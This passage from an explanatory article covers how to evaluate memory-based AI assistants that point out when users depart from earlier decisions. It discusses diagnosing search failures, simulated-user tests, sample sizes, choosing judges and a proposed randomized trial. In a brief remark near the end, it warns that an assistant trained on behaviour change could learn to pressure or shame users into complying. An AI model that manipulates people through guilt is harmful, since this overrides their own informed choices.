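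When the model fails to flag a contradiction, the developer needs to know whether the record was lost, the search failed or the model ignored what it had. Wang and colleagues separated these causes by giving the model the original conversations, then the system's stored notes on those conversations, and finally only what the system's own search found. They looked at the contradictions that GPT-5.4 could handle with the original conversations. OpenClaw's own memory had kept enough information for 71% of them, but its search succeeded in only 34% of those. Training the model to judge better wouldn't fix that search problem.

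### Long conversations

A test needs several exchanges to detect nagging. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests an assistant at several points in a user's history, with a simulated user who keeps supplying information until the assistant's reply meets their preference. A developer could adapt this by having a simulated user book Sunday calls in five different weeks. If the user answers the first reminder of their earlier rule with "I've dropped that rule", every later reminder is an error. If they answer "just this once", another reminder a month later might be reasonable.

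The test should also check whether the assistant keeps complying after a user says "stop reminding me." *PersonaMem-v3* includes a similar check for social media feeds. It tests whether the system still shows less of a topic 24 hours, 72 hours and seven days after a user asks it to.

Long tests matter because small error rates add up. If an assistant has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging a contradiction at each of 50 opportunities, and the errors are independent, the user has a 64% chance of getting at least one false flag. With a 5% error rate, the chance is 92%.

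### How many cases does the test need?

Suppose the developer expects a false-flag rate of about 5% and wants to measure it to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of cases, p the expected rate and d the margin of error. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors on each side of the estimate that gives 95% confidence. The result is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0004, or about 456 cases.

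All 456 cases must be ones where the assistant should not flag a contradiction. Each set of four versions contains three such cases, so the developer needs 152 sets, or 608 cases in total.

The formula also requires independent cases, and versions of the same story aren't independent. A model that misunderstands the choir's plans in one version may misunderstand them in all three. If errors within a set have a correlation of 0.3, the developer needs 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 times as many cases, which is about 730, or 244 sets. Those sets would also contain 244 real departures, enough to measure a missed-flag rate of 20% to within 5 points.

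Questions about the same invented user may also be related. Wang and colleagues checked by treating each of their ten histories as a single unit. The gap between the original conversations and the best memory set-up was still 14 points, with almost the same margin of error, so the problem was small in their case.

A developer who wants separate rates for decisions, resolutions and opinions needs about three times as many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 5% to 3% between two models, the developer would need about 1,500 no-flag cases for each model, or fewer if both answered the same ones. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out serious failures, such as revealing a health complaint on a shared screen. With no failures in 456 cases, the true rate could still be about 0.7%, or one in 150.

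### Who should judge the replies?

AI judges can grade thousands of replies cheaply, and they do well on narrow questions. The Gemini model that graded answers for Wang and colleagues agreed almost perfectly with people on 225 answers (a kappa of 0.963), but it could compare them with lists of right and wrong answers. The two AI judges in the Reconsider study had to choose the better of two replies, and they often disagreed. So an AI judge is better suited to checking whether a reply mentions the 120-ticket limit than to judging whether the reminder would be welcome.

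The developer should test the judge before relying on it. Guo and Wolfe wrote sample replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked whether grading with each rubric matched those labels. For flags, the samples should include polite false flags and blunt correct ones, to show whether the judge is grading politeness instead of correctness.

Human raters are probably better at judging tone, provided they can see the relevant part of the user's history. They will sometimes disagree because the guidelines don't settle the case. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 queries that set principles against each other for *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the guidelines. Honesty and autonomy could conflict in the same way when a user breaks a resolution.

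Such disagreements can help improve the guidelines. OpenAI had people rank replies in cases where the ideal behaviour was subjective, compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Spec, and used the largest differences to propose changes to it. If raters split evenly over a reminder, the developer should reconsider the guideline and leave that case out of the error rates until it is settled.

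Neither kind of judge can tell whether a real user had forgotten their earlier position. The user can, at least sometimes, so after pointing out a contradiction, the assistant could occasionally ask one optional question, "Had you forgotten this?" A user who answers right away still remembers the situation, but irritation at the interruption may affect the answer. After a few weeks, the user knows how things turned out but may need to reread the exchange before answering.

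### Why the measures can disagree

Suppose three users get the same reminder about a Sunday call. Ana is annoyed but moves the call to Monday, and a month later she is glad she did. Ben thanks the assistant and keeps the call on Sunday, and a month later he is still glad he got to think about it. Chloe thanks the assistant and moves the call, but the client goes elsewhere and she wishes the assistant had not reminded her.

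Ana's reminder would be a failure if judged by immediate approval, Ben's if judged by behaviour change, and Chloe's if judged by later endorsement. Approval mostly reflects how the remark felt. Behaviour change measures influence, which an assistant can get by pressuring people as well as by informing them. Behaviour change would be a bad training target because the most effective reminder might be the one that made people feel guiltiest.

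Later endorsement is a better measure, but it also depends on luck. Chloe's reminder was no worse than Ana's, but her client was less patient. It would help to ask, "Given what you knew then, was it right to mention this?" People can't fully set aside what they have learned since, but the question at least directs them to judge the remark instead of the outcome.

### A randomized trial

A trial could collect all three measures. Researchers would recruit adults who already use an assistant with memory and tell them that some participants will get reminders about past positions for eight weeks. The software would check everyone's requests for departures from their past positions, but would flag them only for a randomly chosen half of the participants. Each flag would be either a neutral question or a statement of the earlier position, chosen at random.

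The trial should exclude health, faith, politics and relationships. Every participant should still get warnings about departures from their past positions that could destroy data or lose them a lot of money.

Randomizing users is better than randomizing individual flags alone, because one flag can affect how a user responds to the next. For example, a user who has dismissed four flags may not read the fifth.

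In the silent group, the software would also log the moments when it would have flagged a contradiction. For each participant in both groups, the researchers would choose one flagged or logged moment at random and, four weeks after it, ask what the person remembered deciding. They would show the original words only after the person answered, since seeing them first could change the answer. They would then ask, "Given what you knew at the time, should the assistant have mentioned this?" A "yes" in the silent group indicates a missed flag, and a "no" in the other group indicates an unwelcome one. Participants could also review a small random sample of their other requests to find departures from past positions that the software overlooked.

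Suppose 55% of people in each group say that the assistant should have spoken. The assistant then did what people wanted 55% of the time in the group with flags and 45% of the time in the silent group. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 390 people per group, or about 970 recruits in total if a fifth drop out. They would need more if many participants never depart from a past position in eight weeks. If the share who say the assistant should have spoken differs between the groups, the flags have probably changed what people want from it.

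The researchers should also record whether people changed course, how much work they had to redo, whether they switched flags off, and whether they began to confide in the assistant less. Participants could fill in the questionnaire on preference for consistency at the start. If flags mainly change the behaviour of people who dislike seeming inconsistent, and those people are no happier with the flags a month later, the flags probably work by embarrassing them.
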